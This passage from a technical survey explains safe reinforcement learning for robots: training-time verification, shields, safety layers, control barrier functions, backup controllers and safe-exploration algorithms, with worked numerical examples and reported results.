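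Another way to act on a failed check is to lower the reward. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called CROP, which also writes the properties itself. It works from the robot's own collisions:

1. When the robot hits something, take the sensor readings from one step earlier and the action it chose.
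2. Draw a small box around those readings and add the rule that the policy must not choose that action inside it.
3. If a similar rule exists for the same action, merge the two into one box that covers both.
4. Sample 10,000 points in each box and calculate how often the current policy would choose the forbidden action. Subtract this share from the reward as a penalty.

One collision gives the policy information about a range of similar situations. CROP discards its rules at the start of each episode to keep their number manageable. Merging two boxes may also forbid an action where it would be harmless, since the combined box includes everything between them.

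Marzari and colleagues trained a simulated TurtleBot3 among fixed or moving obstacles, with ten runs per method. They compared CROP with a plain penalty for collisions, a penalty based on five hand-written properties, and PPO with a cost multiplier. After training, they used a formal verifier to measure violations of five hand-written properties, and counted successes and collisions in a new environment.

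| Method | Violation rates added up, moving obstacles | Violation rates added up, fixed obstacles | Successes, new environment | Collisions, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.66% | 1.74% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Hand-written properties | 1.83% | 1.89% | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Cost multiplier | 2.03% | 2.22% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Collision penalty | 2.17% | 2.58% | 8.4 | 2.4 |

CROP had the lowest total in both environments, but its advantage is small. It was best on three of the five properties in each, and most of the differences from the hand-written version are within the variation between runs. Marzari and colleagues also report up to 11,740 fewer collisions during training, but they got this figure by converting a 5.87-point difference in violation rate into a number of sampled points, which implies 200,000 points in total. A sampled point is a violation if the policy would choose a forbidden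 action there, which is not the same as a collision.

The policies trained on hand-written properties violated the five verified rules less than the policies trained with a plain collision penalty, yet they had about 35 times as many collisions in the new environment. A low violation rate on a short list of rules therefore did not predict how often the robot would hit something in unfamiliar surroundings. CROP learns its rules from collisions, so nobody has to write the list, but it can't prevent the first collision of each kind.

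With a model of a robot's motion, researchers can check a policy for possible collisions before any happen. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) divide the possible positions and speeds of a simulated robot into cells. At every round of retraining, they use interval bounds to calculate everywhere the robot could be one step after starting in a given cell. Where that area overlaps an obstacle, they add a penalty to the training objective and split the cell to check it more finely. This gives each version of the network a worst-case bound on how far it can break the safety limits. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but require more computation. However, the method requires the equations of motion, and the network learns by imitating recorded safe trajectories rather than by trial and error.

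### What limits verification during training

The main obstacle to proofs is the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input splits a box with n inputs into 2^n smaller ones. That gives four boxes for the invented network, which has two inputs, but about 2.1 million for the TurtleBot3 network of Corsi and colleagues, which has 21. A verifier can save work by splitting one input at a time, and only where the result is undecided. Even so, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Marzari and colleagues therefore used sampling during training and formally verified only the final policies.

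Exact checks of long-term behaviour face a similar obstacle. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) start from the initial state, find the action a trained policy would take, add every state that could follow, and repeat this until they have covered every relevant state the policy can reach. The program Storm then calculates the exact probability of an unsafe event. The method needs a formal model of the environment and a manageable number of reachable states. Gross and Spieker apply it to finished policies. Following a training run this way would require rebuilding the set of states for every checkpoint, because each policy reaches different ones. RARE tests a series of policies during training, but it produces statistical estimates rather than proofs.

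Someone also has to decide what counts as unsafe, and the number of violated properties depends partly on how strict that definition is. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 properties for Atari video games and checked agents trained with five leading algorithms of the time by playing out every course a game could take from its varying starts. Twenty-four of the properties failed for all the agents, and only four held for all of them. Some failures concerned simple rules, such as not firing a gun so often that it overheats. But the list also classes any bowling throw that isn't a strike as unsafe, and Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties highly subjective.

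Verification, like ordinary testing, can check a different policy from the one that acts during training. The properties above concern the highest-scoring action, but a policy that is still exploring sometimes picks another. Suppose a checkpoint has a safe rate of 100% but chooses a random action 5% of the time. If one of its three actions leads into a hazard zone, the robot will still take that action in about 1.7% of the situations verified as safe.

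## Filters and backup controllers that block unsafe actions during learning

A safety filter checks each action before the robot executes it, so the robot can behave safely even when the network is untrained or picks actions at random. Testing a checkpoint can show that a policy is unsafe, but only after training has produced it. Four filter designs are common.

| Design | What it needs | What it does at every step | What it guarantees |
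|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A model with finitely many states and a formal safety rule | Allows only actions after which the robot can still keep the rule | The robot never breaks the rule, if the model is right |
| Safety layer | A formula that predicts the next cost from the action | Moves the action to the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit | The predicted cost stays within the limit, which says nothing about errors in the prediction |
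| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a function that is positive inside a safe set | Changes the action as little as possible while keeping the function from falling below zero | The robot stays in the safe set, if the equations are right |
| Backup controller | A controller that can bring the robot to safety and a model for simulating it | Lets an action pass if the backup would still work afterwards, and otherwise applies the backup | The robot always has a way back to safety, if the simulation is right |

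### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build one. An engineer writes a safety rule, such as "the robot never enters a hazard zone", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program then combines the rule with a model of the environment to compute which actions are safe in each state.

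Take a robot on a straight track with a hazard that begins at cell 5. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, up to a maximum of 3. It then moves forward by its new speed. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Mark every state in which all actions take the robot straight into the hazard. These are cell 4 at speed 2 or 3, and cell 3 at speed 3.
2. Mark every state in which all actions lead to the hazard or to a marked state. This adds cell 2 at speed 3, because braking there takes the robot to cell 4 at speed 2.
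3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. Here the next pass finds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that avoid the hazard and all marked states.

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 at speed 2. Speeding up would take it into the hazard. Keeping its speed would take it to cell 4, which is harmless, but from there it could not stop in time. The shield blocks both actions and leaves only braking. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, and that action leads to another unmarked state, so a robot that starts in an unmarked state always has a safe action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

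The calculation is practical only for small models, because the work of building the shield grows exponentially with the number of states. Giacobbe and Kroening had no such model of the Atari games they checked, so they ran the game emulator a few steps ahead before each action and blocked actions that could lead to an unsafe state within those steps. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent all the violations they considered simple, such as the overheating gun. It can't prevent a missed throw in bowling, where the mistake happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins. They added this shield to agents that had finished training, so they did not measure its effect on learning.

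### Safety layers

Dalal and colleagues proposed the safety layer in 2018 for actions that vary continuously, such as motor commands. Suppose the network proposes a command of 0.8, the layer predicts the next cost as 0.3 + 0.5a for a command a, and the limit is 0.6. The proposed command has a predicted cost of 0.7, which is 0.1 too high. The layer therefore solves

minimise (a − 0.8)² subject to 0.3 + 0.5a ≤ 0.6.

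The constraint means that a can be at most 0.6, so the corrected command is 0.6. One can get the same result by dividing the excess cost by the slope, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and subtracting it from the proposal. With several motors, g is the list of slopes, and the correction is

a_new = a − [max(0, predicted cost − limit) / ‖g‖²] g.

A robot can compute this correction in almost no time. But the corrected action always lies exactly on the predicted limit, so any underestimate of the cost causes a violation. If the true slope is 0.6, the corrected command has a cost of 0.66. If the designer knows that the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.05, lowering the limit to 0.55 restores safety but reduces the largest permitted command to 0.5. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as one with probabilistic guarantees, because such methods sometimes fail to detect unsafe actions.

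A correct one-step prediction can also come too late to prevent a violation. On the track, a layer that checked only the next cell would let the robot enter cell 4 at speed 2.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

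For a wheeled robot heading straight for a hazard zone, h could be the distance x to the zone. At speed v, this distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αx. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when 2 metres away and up to 0.1 metres per second when 20 centimetres away. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at 2 metres, the filter lowers the speed to 1 metre per second.

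For many machines the effect of a command enters the equations of motion as a straight line:

rate of change of the state s = f(s) + g(s) a.

The limit on h is then also linear in the action a, so a standard solver can quickly find the nearest allowed action. Krasowski and colleagues note that the hard part is finding h, especially when obstacles move.

Distance works as a barrier function only if the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot moving towards the zone at v = 2 metres per second, with maximum braking of b = 1 metre per second squared, needs v²/(2b) = 2 metres to stop. If it is one metre away, h is still positive, but no command can keep it out. A valid barrier function has to account for the stopping distance, for example h = x − v²/(2b), where x is the distance to the zone. For a machine with many joints and limited motors, nobody may know the right formula.

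### Backup controllers

The filter can use simulation instead of the formula. Suppose the backup controller is full braking, the robot is 2.5 metres from the zone and moving at 1.5 metres per second, and it chooses an action once a second. If the policy proposes coasting, the robot would cover 1.5 metres in the next second and then need 1.125 metres to stop. The total, 2.625 metres, is more than the distance to the zone, so the filter applies the brakes. If the policy proposes gentle braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot would cover 1.25 metres in the next second and then need 0.5 metres to stop. The total is 1.75 metres, so the filter allows the action.

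The filter allows an action only if full braking will still work at the next step, so it always has a safe action left, whatever the policy proposes.

A weak backup makes this filter too strict, since it blocks every place from which that one controller can't return. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with RLBUS, a method that trains a neural network as an extra backup while another network learns the task. It starts from small backup sets, which are regions that simple controllers are known to hold indefinitely. For each backup controller j, it calculates

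h_j(s) = the smaller of (1) the lowest safety margin along the simulated path and (2) the margin inside a backup set at the end of the path.

A positive h_j means that controller j would bring the robot to a backup set without leaving the safe set on the way. The largest h_j then serves as the barrier function. Each step has four parts:

1. Simulate every backup controller from the current state for a fixed time.
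2. Calculate each h_j and a smooth version of their maximum, h.
3. Find the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition on h.
4. Close to the edge, blend this action with those of the backup controllers that still work. If the margin is used up, follow a single backup controller.

An untrained backup network cannot make the system unsafe, because where its simulated path fails, its h_j is negative and the filter relies on the other controllers. As the network improves, it succeeds from more states and the region open to exploration grows. Rabiee and Safari prove that a state that starts in this region always stays there. The proof requires exact equations of motion, backup controllers that keep the state inside their sets, and a safety margin to cover the gaps between simulated time points. The required margin is half the time between points, multiplied by the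 highest speed at which the state can change and by the steepness of the safety function.

A test of RLBUS used a simulated pendulum with limited motor force. The task was to hold the pendulum about 46 degrees from upright, but neither of the two simple backup controllers could guarantee a return from that angle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | several | not limited by a filter |
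| SAC with two fixed backups | none | lower than with RLBUS |
| SAC with RLBUS | none | higher than with fixed backups |

After 100 episodes, the extra backup had enlarged the explorable region enough to include the target. The comparison with fixed backups is good evidence that a strict filter can keep a policy from reaching its best performance and that a better backup can recover part of this loss. The count of zero violations is weaker evidence, because the filter used the pendulum's exact equations and the pendulum has only two state variables, angle and speed.

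### Recovery without a model

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses a backup controller where no exact model is available. Before training on the task, the method learns from recorded data which situations tend to lead to violations. It then uses two policies so that neither has to balance reward against safety. The task policy only maximises reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely.

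*Recovery RL* compares its method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, two of which involve handling objects, and on a physical robot that avoids obstacles using camera images. Its method achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on the robot. The physical result matters because most of the evidence about filters comes from simulators. But the ratio combines learning speed with safety. A threefold improvement could mean a third as many violations, three times as many successes or something in between, and some violations would remain in each case.

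A learned filter that rarely makes mistakes can still let many violations through over a long training run. If it misses one unsafe action in 1,000 and the policy proposes 100 unsafe actions per episode, the robot commits a violation about once every ten episodes, or about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes.

### What blocked actions do to learning

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they change the action. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or by a backup controller. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a safety layer does. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

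They compared all three filters, using the same safe set for each, on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten seeds each and added random disturbances within the range the filters allowed for. No filtered run violated a constraint, while the unfiltered algorithms kept violating constraints even after their reward had levelled off. The filtered policies earned more reward at the start and learned at least as fast as the unfiltered ones.

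A filter can speed up learning because it leaves fewer actions to try and keeps the robot away from situations that provide little information about the task. It can also slow learning because the robot gets no data on how the environment behaves in the blocked region. Which effect is larger depends on the task. Holding a drone steady requires no risky manoeuvres, so these two tests probably favour filters more than a task whose best solution runs close to the safety limit would.

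Replacement did best on the quadrotor on average and intervened much less often than projection. This may be because projection makes the robot try the edge of the safe range far more often than any other command. If proposed commands range evenly from −1 to 1 and the limit is 0.6, a fifth of them are too high. Projection changes each of those to exactly 0.6, while random replacement spreads them over the whole safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often left few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row quickly used up the robot's room to manoeuvre.

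Filters also block harmless actions, because a filter with a hard safety guarantee must reject any action it can't prove safe. A robot with a very cautious filter might learn only to stand at the side of the road.

### Proposed or executed action

When the network outputs an action of 0.8 and the filter changes it to 0.6 before the robot executes it, the training data can contain either action. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of handling this choice on a quadrotor.

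| Entry in the training data | Example | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, reward received | 0.8, reward for 0.6 | good | much worse than with replacement |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty for the intervention | 0.8, reduced reward | best | best |
| Executed action, reward received | 0.6, reward for 0.6 | worse than recording the proposal | better than recording the proposal |
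| Both the executed action and the penalised proposal | two entries | worse than recording the proposal | better than recording the proposal |

Recording the executed action is accurate because that action produced the result. But on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that every action in the data came from the current policy, which isn't true of an action the filter changed. The mismatch is larger with replacement, which can pick an action far from the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

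The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both kinds of filter, and the reward was higher than the average for the unfiltered algorithms. That average includes some algorithms that learned slowly, so the filtered policies may not have beaten the best unfiltered one. The right size of penalty may differ between tasks.

### A network that relies on its filter

Recording the proposed action without a penalty can teach a network to propose unsafe actions. Suppose the reward equals the executed command and the filter caps commands at 0.6, so every proposal from 0.6 to 1 receives a reward of 0.6. If exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy centered at 0.6 averages a reward of 0.56, because half of its proposals fall below the cap. A policy centered at 0.8 averages 0.599, so training pushes the policy into the unsafe range. The filter keeps the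 robot from exceeding 0.6, but if it were removed, the robot would execute 0.8, which has a cost of 0.7 in the safety layer example.

A penalty on corrections reverses this. If each unit of correction subtracts one unit of reward, aiming at 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for aiming at 0.8. However, half of the noisy proposals are still above 0.6 and therefore unsafe. With a penalty nine times as large, the best target is 0.47, and about 10% of proposals are still unsafe.

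One could test this dependence directly by switching off the filter after training, repeating the same episodes and counting violations again. Krasowski and colleagues, and Rabiee and Safari, report zero violations in runs with the filter on, so their results don't show what the policies had learned about safety. The intervention rate gives only indirect evidence of how a policy would behave without the filter. If a filter still corrects one step in 1,000 at the end of training, and these corrections are independent, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but the first uncorrected mistake can take the robot into a situation that the filter had kept out of the training data, where the network's behaviour is hard to predict. A fair test should therefore compare whole episodes and include a policy trained without a filter.

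An engineer who keeps the filter after training needs one that runs fast enough on the robot's own computer. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, developed a method called Aegis that writes very short filters for trained networks. One of their filters for a quadcopter calculates a safe command from the tilt angle η and the turning rate ω,

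κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω,

and uses κ instead of the network's command whenever the two differ by more than 0.59. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, κ is −0.31, so the filter accepts commands between −0.90 and 0.28. Across the systems they tested, these filters corrected every unsafe command. They took less than half as much extra computing time as those of an earlier method, which evaluated long polynomials, and the earlier method intervened about 1.5 times as often. Shi and colleagues also tried using the filters without the networks and concluded that the systems needed both to be safe and stable.

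### Policies that are safe by construction

A robot needs no filter if every sequence of actions available to its policy is safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, April 2026) applies this idea to a quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. The network picks a feedback controller from a fixed list, and that controller turns the quadcopter's deviation from its planned path into motor commands. The controllers differ in how strongly they react to a deviation.

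All the evidence comes from a simulated quadcopter. Tsai and colleagues ran 40 flights with the trained policy and 40 with each of three variants that picked controllers at random 10%, 30% or 100% of the time. None of the flights ended unsafely, but with only 40 flights per policy, each policy's failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The average return fell from −1,873 for the trained policy to −2,353 for fully random choices, and the number of switches between controllers rose from 27 to 987 per 1,000-step flight. The random flights resemble early exploration, but Tsai and colleagues did not report whether any violations occurred during training itself.

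The April proof also has a gap. It concludes that the quadcopter stays safe under any sequence of controllers because each controller is stable when used alone, but switching between stable controllers can make errors grow. Suppose one controller turns a pair of errors (x, y) into (2y, 0) and a second turns it into (0, 2x). Either one alone removes all error within two steps. But if the policy alternates between them, starting with the second, the errors go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), doubling at every step.

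A follow-up in September 2026 closes the gap. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, measure the size of the error z with a single function for all controllers:

V(z) = zᵀ P z,

where P is a fixed matrix. They look for a P with which every controller reduces V whenever the error is large. All states with V at or below a chosen level ρ then form a region that no controller leaves. Switching does not change the state at that instant, so it does not change V either, and random exploration is as safe as the trained policy. In the example with two controllers, no such P exists.

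A list of 81 controllers passed this test. A second list of 81 with a wider range of reaction strengths failed it, although each of its controllers was stable alone. In 700 simulated flights with the first list, starting at 5% to 90% of the permitted level ρ, the quadcopter never left the region. The trained policy did modestly better than one fixed controller from the middle of the list, reducing the average hover error from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres. The guarantee restricts the policy to 81 similar controllers, which leaves it little room to improve.

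### When the model is wrong

The September proof assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits and no delay. Tsai and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail. "Safe" in the table means the quadcopter stayed high enough, close enough to its target and reasonably upright. "On time" means it arrived by the deadline. Each figure covers 200 flights with trained policies.

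| Condition | List with shared proof: safe / on time | List without it: safe / on time |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind, 2 metres per second | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensor noise | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Delay of 60 milliseconds | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, wrong model, noise and delay together | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

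With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe, including those that used the list with the shared proof. The policies with that list tolerated moderate errors well, but the proof doesn't cover delay, so it does not explain why. The second list contains more aggressive controllers, and reacting strongly to old measurements often causes instability. The difference at 60 milliseconds may therefore come from how aggressive the controllers are.

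Designers can make a filter account for known errors by planning for the worst case. In the braking example, a robot at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.125 metres to stop. If worn brakes deliver only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 1.41 metres, and a filter that still uses 1.125 metres will let it into the zone. If the speed reading can also be 0.1 metres per second too low, the robot may need 1.6 metres, and an error of 0.1 metres in the distance reading brings the total to 1.7. The filter then has to start braking about 50% farther from the zone than it would with an exact model, which blocks more harmless actions and leaves the policy less to explore.

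This works only if the errors have known limits. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, and that the sensors and the software that interprets their data also need verification. If a camera system fails to detect a hazard zone altogether, no reasonable margin would cover the error.

Even a perfect model doesn't help with hazards missing from the safety rule, such as the vase in the wheeled robot's task. The proof by Tsai and colleagues covers only deviations from the planned path, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid a wall built across that path. People and other vehicles are even harder to guard against, because they can hit a robot that isn't moving. Designers therefore often settle for a weaker rule that doesn't count a collision as the robot's violation if someone else caused it.

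### States with no safe action

All four designs assume that the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe. If training starts at cell 4 at speed 2, the shield has no safe action to allow. During an episode, a gust of wind stronger than the model allows for can also push a robot into a state from which it can't stay safe. With a safety layer, there may be no command that satisfies the constraint. For example, if the predicted cost is 0.65 + 0.02a and the command a ranges from −1 to 1, the lowest possible predicted cost is 0.63, above the limit of 0.6.

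Rounding errors can stop the solver from finding a safe action even when one exists. Krasowski and colleagues ran into this with projection, and they recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a backup controller. A backup that has already passed its check is still safe in that case. After an unexpected push it may not be, and then the filter can only limit the harm, for example by braking as hard as possible. The designer has to choose that response before training starts, because a policy that has always had a working filter has not been trained on such states.

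## What must be known beforehand to learn without violations

Every safety filter relies on something that people supply before training, such as equations of motion or a controller that can stop the robot. Without any such knowledge, a robot can't be guaranteed to stay safe while it learns. Suppose it stands at a fork and must enter one of two tunnels. One leads to the goal and the other has a shaft that would destroy the robot, but the entrances look identical. Let q be the probability that its learning algorithm picks the left tunnel. The robot falls in with probability q if the shaft is on the left, and 1 − q if the shaft is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk.

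A larger network or more computing power would not help, because nothing the robot has observed distinguishes the tunnels. If the robot is also allowed to wait at the fork, it can stay safe by waiting, but it never learns which tunnel leads to the goal.

Safe exploration becomes possible if the robot can recognise a dangerous tunnel while it can still turn back, for instance because the floor always slopes gradually towards a shaft. It is also possible if the limit applies to average cost and the robot knows a safe policy. Suppose the wrong tunnel costs 100 units instead of destroying the robot, waiting costs nothing, and the limit is 25 units per episode. The robot can then enter an untried tunnel in one episode out of four, because its average cost is at most 25 even if it always picks the wrong one.

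### Growing a safe set from smoothness

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published in 2015, assumes that safety changes gradually. Let m(x) be the safety margin at position x, where a negative margin means danger, and let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. If the robot knows that the margin at x is at least l(x), then every position x′ with

l(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ 0

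is safe as well. Suppose L is 1 and the margin at position 0 is 2. Positions up to 2 must then be safe, although the robot has never been there. It drives to 2 and measures a margin of 1, which extends the safe set to 3. The table continues the example with a true margin of 2 − 0.5x, which the robot doesn't know.

| Position measured | Margin found | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
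| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

The true edge is at 4, and each measurement halves the remaining distance to it.

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt models the unknown margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for every position. It uses the bottom of this range as l(x). If the measured margin of 1 could be wrong by 0.3, the safe set extends only to 2.7. Among the safe positions that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt next tries the one with the widest range. With high probability it never tries an unsafe position, provided it starts from a safe one and both L and the statistical model are right.

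A value of L that is too small can be dangerous. If the margin beyond position 2 actually falls by 2 per unit, it reaches zero at 2.5, but a robot using L = 1 would drive on to 3. A designer who is unsure can choose a larger L, but the robot will then explore more slowly. With L = 2, the robot in the table would need ten measurements instead of four to get within 0.25 of the edge.

The method also needs a signal that changes gradually as a violation gets closer. The wheeled robot's cost is zero until the robot enters a hazard zone, so it doesn't show how close the nearest zone is. The distance to that zone would work much better, because it shrinks by at most one metre for each metre the robot drives.

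### A way back, and places that stay out of reach

SafeOpt suits problems in which each trial starts afresh, such as tuning the settings of a controller. A robot that explores a landscape has to travel to each new place and could get stuck there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this in 2016 with SafeMDP, which adds a state to the safe set only if it meets three conditions:

1. The smoothness argument shows that the state is safe.
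2. The robot can reach it through states already known to be safe.
3. The robot can get back from it to those states, again without passing through unknown ones.

A ledge at the bottom of a steep step may be safe to stand on but still fail the third condition, because the robot can roll down to it but not climb back up. Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover that had to avoid steep slopes while exploring terrain based on elevation data from Mars. The rover did not know the terrain, but the method assumes that it knows exactly where each movement would take it.

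Neither method can reach some safe places. Suppose positions 4 to 5 are a hazard and everything beyond is safe. If the margin at position 3 were large enough to show that position 6 is safe, it would also show that 4.5 is safe, which it isn't. The safe set therefore stops at 4 however many measurements the robot takes. The proofs for SafeOpt and SafeMDP compare the result with the best that the robot can reach from its starting set, which may be much worse than the best safe solution overall. An engineer who knows a safe point on the far side could add it to the starting set, but someone would still have to carry a ground robot across the hazard.

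### Learning how the world moves as well

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that the robot knows the effects of its actions. It learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses optimistic predictions within this uncertainty to look for useful experience, but it accepts only plans that would meet the cost limit even under pessimistic predictions.

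The proof for ActSafe covers both safety during learning and the quality of the final policy. It requires smooth dynamics and costs, an uncertainty estimate that contains the truth with high probability, and safe behaviour to start from. For harder tasks, including control from camera images, As and colleagues use neural networks as the model and report safe exploration in simulated benchmarks. The proof doesn't apply to these networks, because their uncertainty estimates can be wrong. For example, if five networks are trained only on braking on dry floors, their predictions of the braking distance on a wet floor may be similar but all wrong. A method that measures uncertainty by how much the predictions differ would then add no extra caution.

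Wendl and colleagues require safety in every episode and start with a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data. Their robot explores with a learned model and returns to the conservative policy when a pessimistic prediction shows that it might otherwise exceed the safety limit. Their guarantee depends on both the model's uncertainty estimates and the conservative policy being safe in the real environment.

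### Starting from a policy that is known to be safe

When the constraint limits expected cost, a known safe policy can fully replace assumptions about smoothness. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits as a natural candidate. The safe policy doesn't need to perform well, but its expected cost c₀ must be strictly below the budget d, because the gap d − c₀ is the room for exploration.

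Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how to use this room in problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following in every episode:

1. Estimate rewards, costs and the probabilities of moving between states from all earlier episodes.
2. Add an error allowance to each cost estimate, so that the algorithm is pessimistic about safety. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of times the robot has tried that action in that state.
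3. Add an even larger allowance to each reward estimate, so that the algorithm is optimistic about reward.
4. If the safe policy's own pessimistic cost is still above the midpoint between c₀ and d, run the safe policy again.
5. Otherwise, find all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Pessimism about cost keeps the robot safe, but on its own it could leave the robot repeating what it already knows. Optimism about reward encourages the robot to try actions it has rarely taken. Pessimism may rule out the best policy at first, so the proof needs an especially large reward allowance to compensate. This allowance grows as the gap d − c₀ gets smaller.

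The robot can collect data on an unfamiliar route and stay within its cost budget by taking the route rarely. Suppose the budget is 25, the safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 10, and the new route has a pessimistic cost of C. The robot can then take the new route in up to (25 − 10) / (C − 10) of its episodes.

| Pessimistic cost of the new route | Largest share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (nothing known) | 1.5% |
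| 60 | 30% |
| 35 | 60% |
| 25 | 100% |

The first trials are rare, but their data lowers the pessimistic cost, which allows more frequent trials. The algorithm randomises individual actions, which can produce the same average costs and rewards as randomly picking a route at the start of each episode.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with any chosen probability below 1, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost within the budget. This doesn't solve the problem of the fatal tunnel, because the robot in the first row of the table still takes a route it knows nothing about in 1.5% of episodes, and if that route is fatal, the robot is lost. A budget of zero rules out such trials, but then no policy can be strictly below the budget, so the method can't explore. A rule that the robot must never break therefore requires knowledge about untried actions, such as smoothness or a model.

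The guarantee also delays exploration. One example is a small problem with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which the safe policy's cost is 1 below the budget. For 95% confidence over 100 million episodes, the formula adds about 584/√N to the estimated cost of each step, where N is the number of earlier visits. Even if the safe policy passes through the same five states in every episode, the robot has to repeat it about 34 million times before it may try anything else. Most of this delay comes from worst-case allowances for errors in the learned model, so a sharper analysis might shorten it considerably.

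OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is for cases where the designer has no strictly safe policy but knows that one exists and what its cost is. It applies a multiplier to the cost and trains with a tighter budget, d − ε_k, where the margin ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k over episodes k. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but this total is a signed sum, so episodes under budget can offset violations in others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in early episodes.

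### How violations and regret grow with the number of episodes

Theoretical papers usually measure safety during learning by how fast the total violation grows over K episodes. If the total grows with √K, the average per episode approaches zero, because training 100 times longer raises the total tenfold and so cuts the average to a tenth. The same is true of regret, the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy.

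Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved √K bounds on both regret and violation for several algorithms that start without a safe policy. These algorithms are optimistic about cost as well as reward. If a route has an estimated cost of 40 with a possible error of 20, they treat its cost as 20, so the route falls within a budget of 25 and the robot tries it. OptPess-LP would treat the same cost as 60. Optimism about cost makes exploration easy, but by design it produces violations until the robot has enough data to rule out the unsafe routes.

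The bounds differ in whether staying under budget in one episode can offset a violation in another. Two of the algorithms solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in every episode, and their bounds add up only the excess over the budget. The other two use cost multipliers, which need less computation, but their bounds cover only the signed sum, which allows such offsetting. Efroni and colleagues believe this weakness reflects how multiplier methods behave, not just a shortcoming of the proof, and they left open whether such a method could have a bound without cancellation.

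Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found the first efficient multiplier method with such a bound. It damps the swings in cost by rewarding some randomness in the policy and by letting the multiplier λ lose a small fraction of its value in each round:

λ_new = (1 − ητ) λ + η (J_c − d),

where η is the learning rate and τ sets the strength of the damping. As before, λ can't fall below zero, and here it also has an upper limit.

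In the earlier toy model of a cost multiplier, the cost swung between about 15 and 35 forever. If λ loses 10% of its value at each step, the swings shrink by about 5% per step, but the cost settles at 29 instead of 25. The permanent excess of 4 keeps λ at 2 despite the loss. Weaker damping would leave a smaller excess but let the swings last longer. Müller and colleagues therefore choose the strength of the damping carefully and prove that total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

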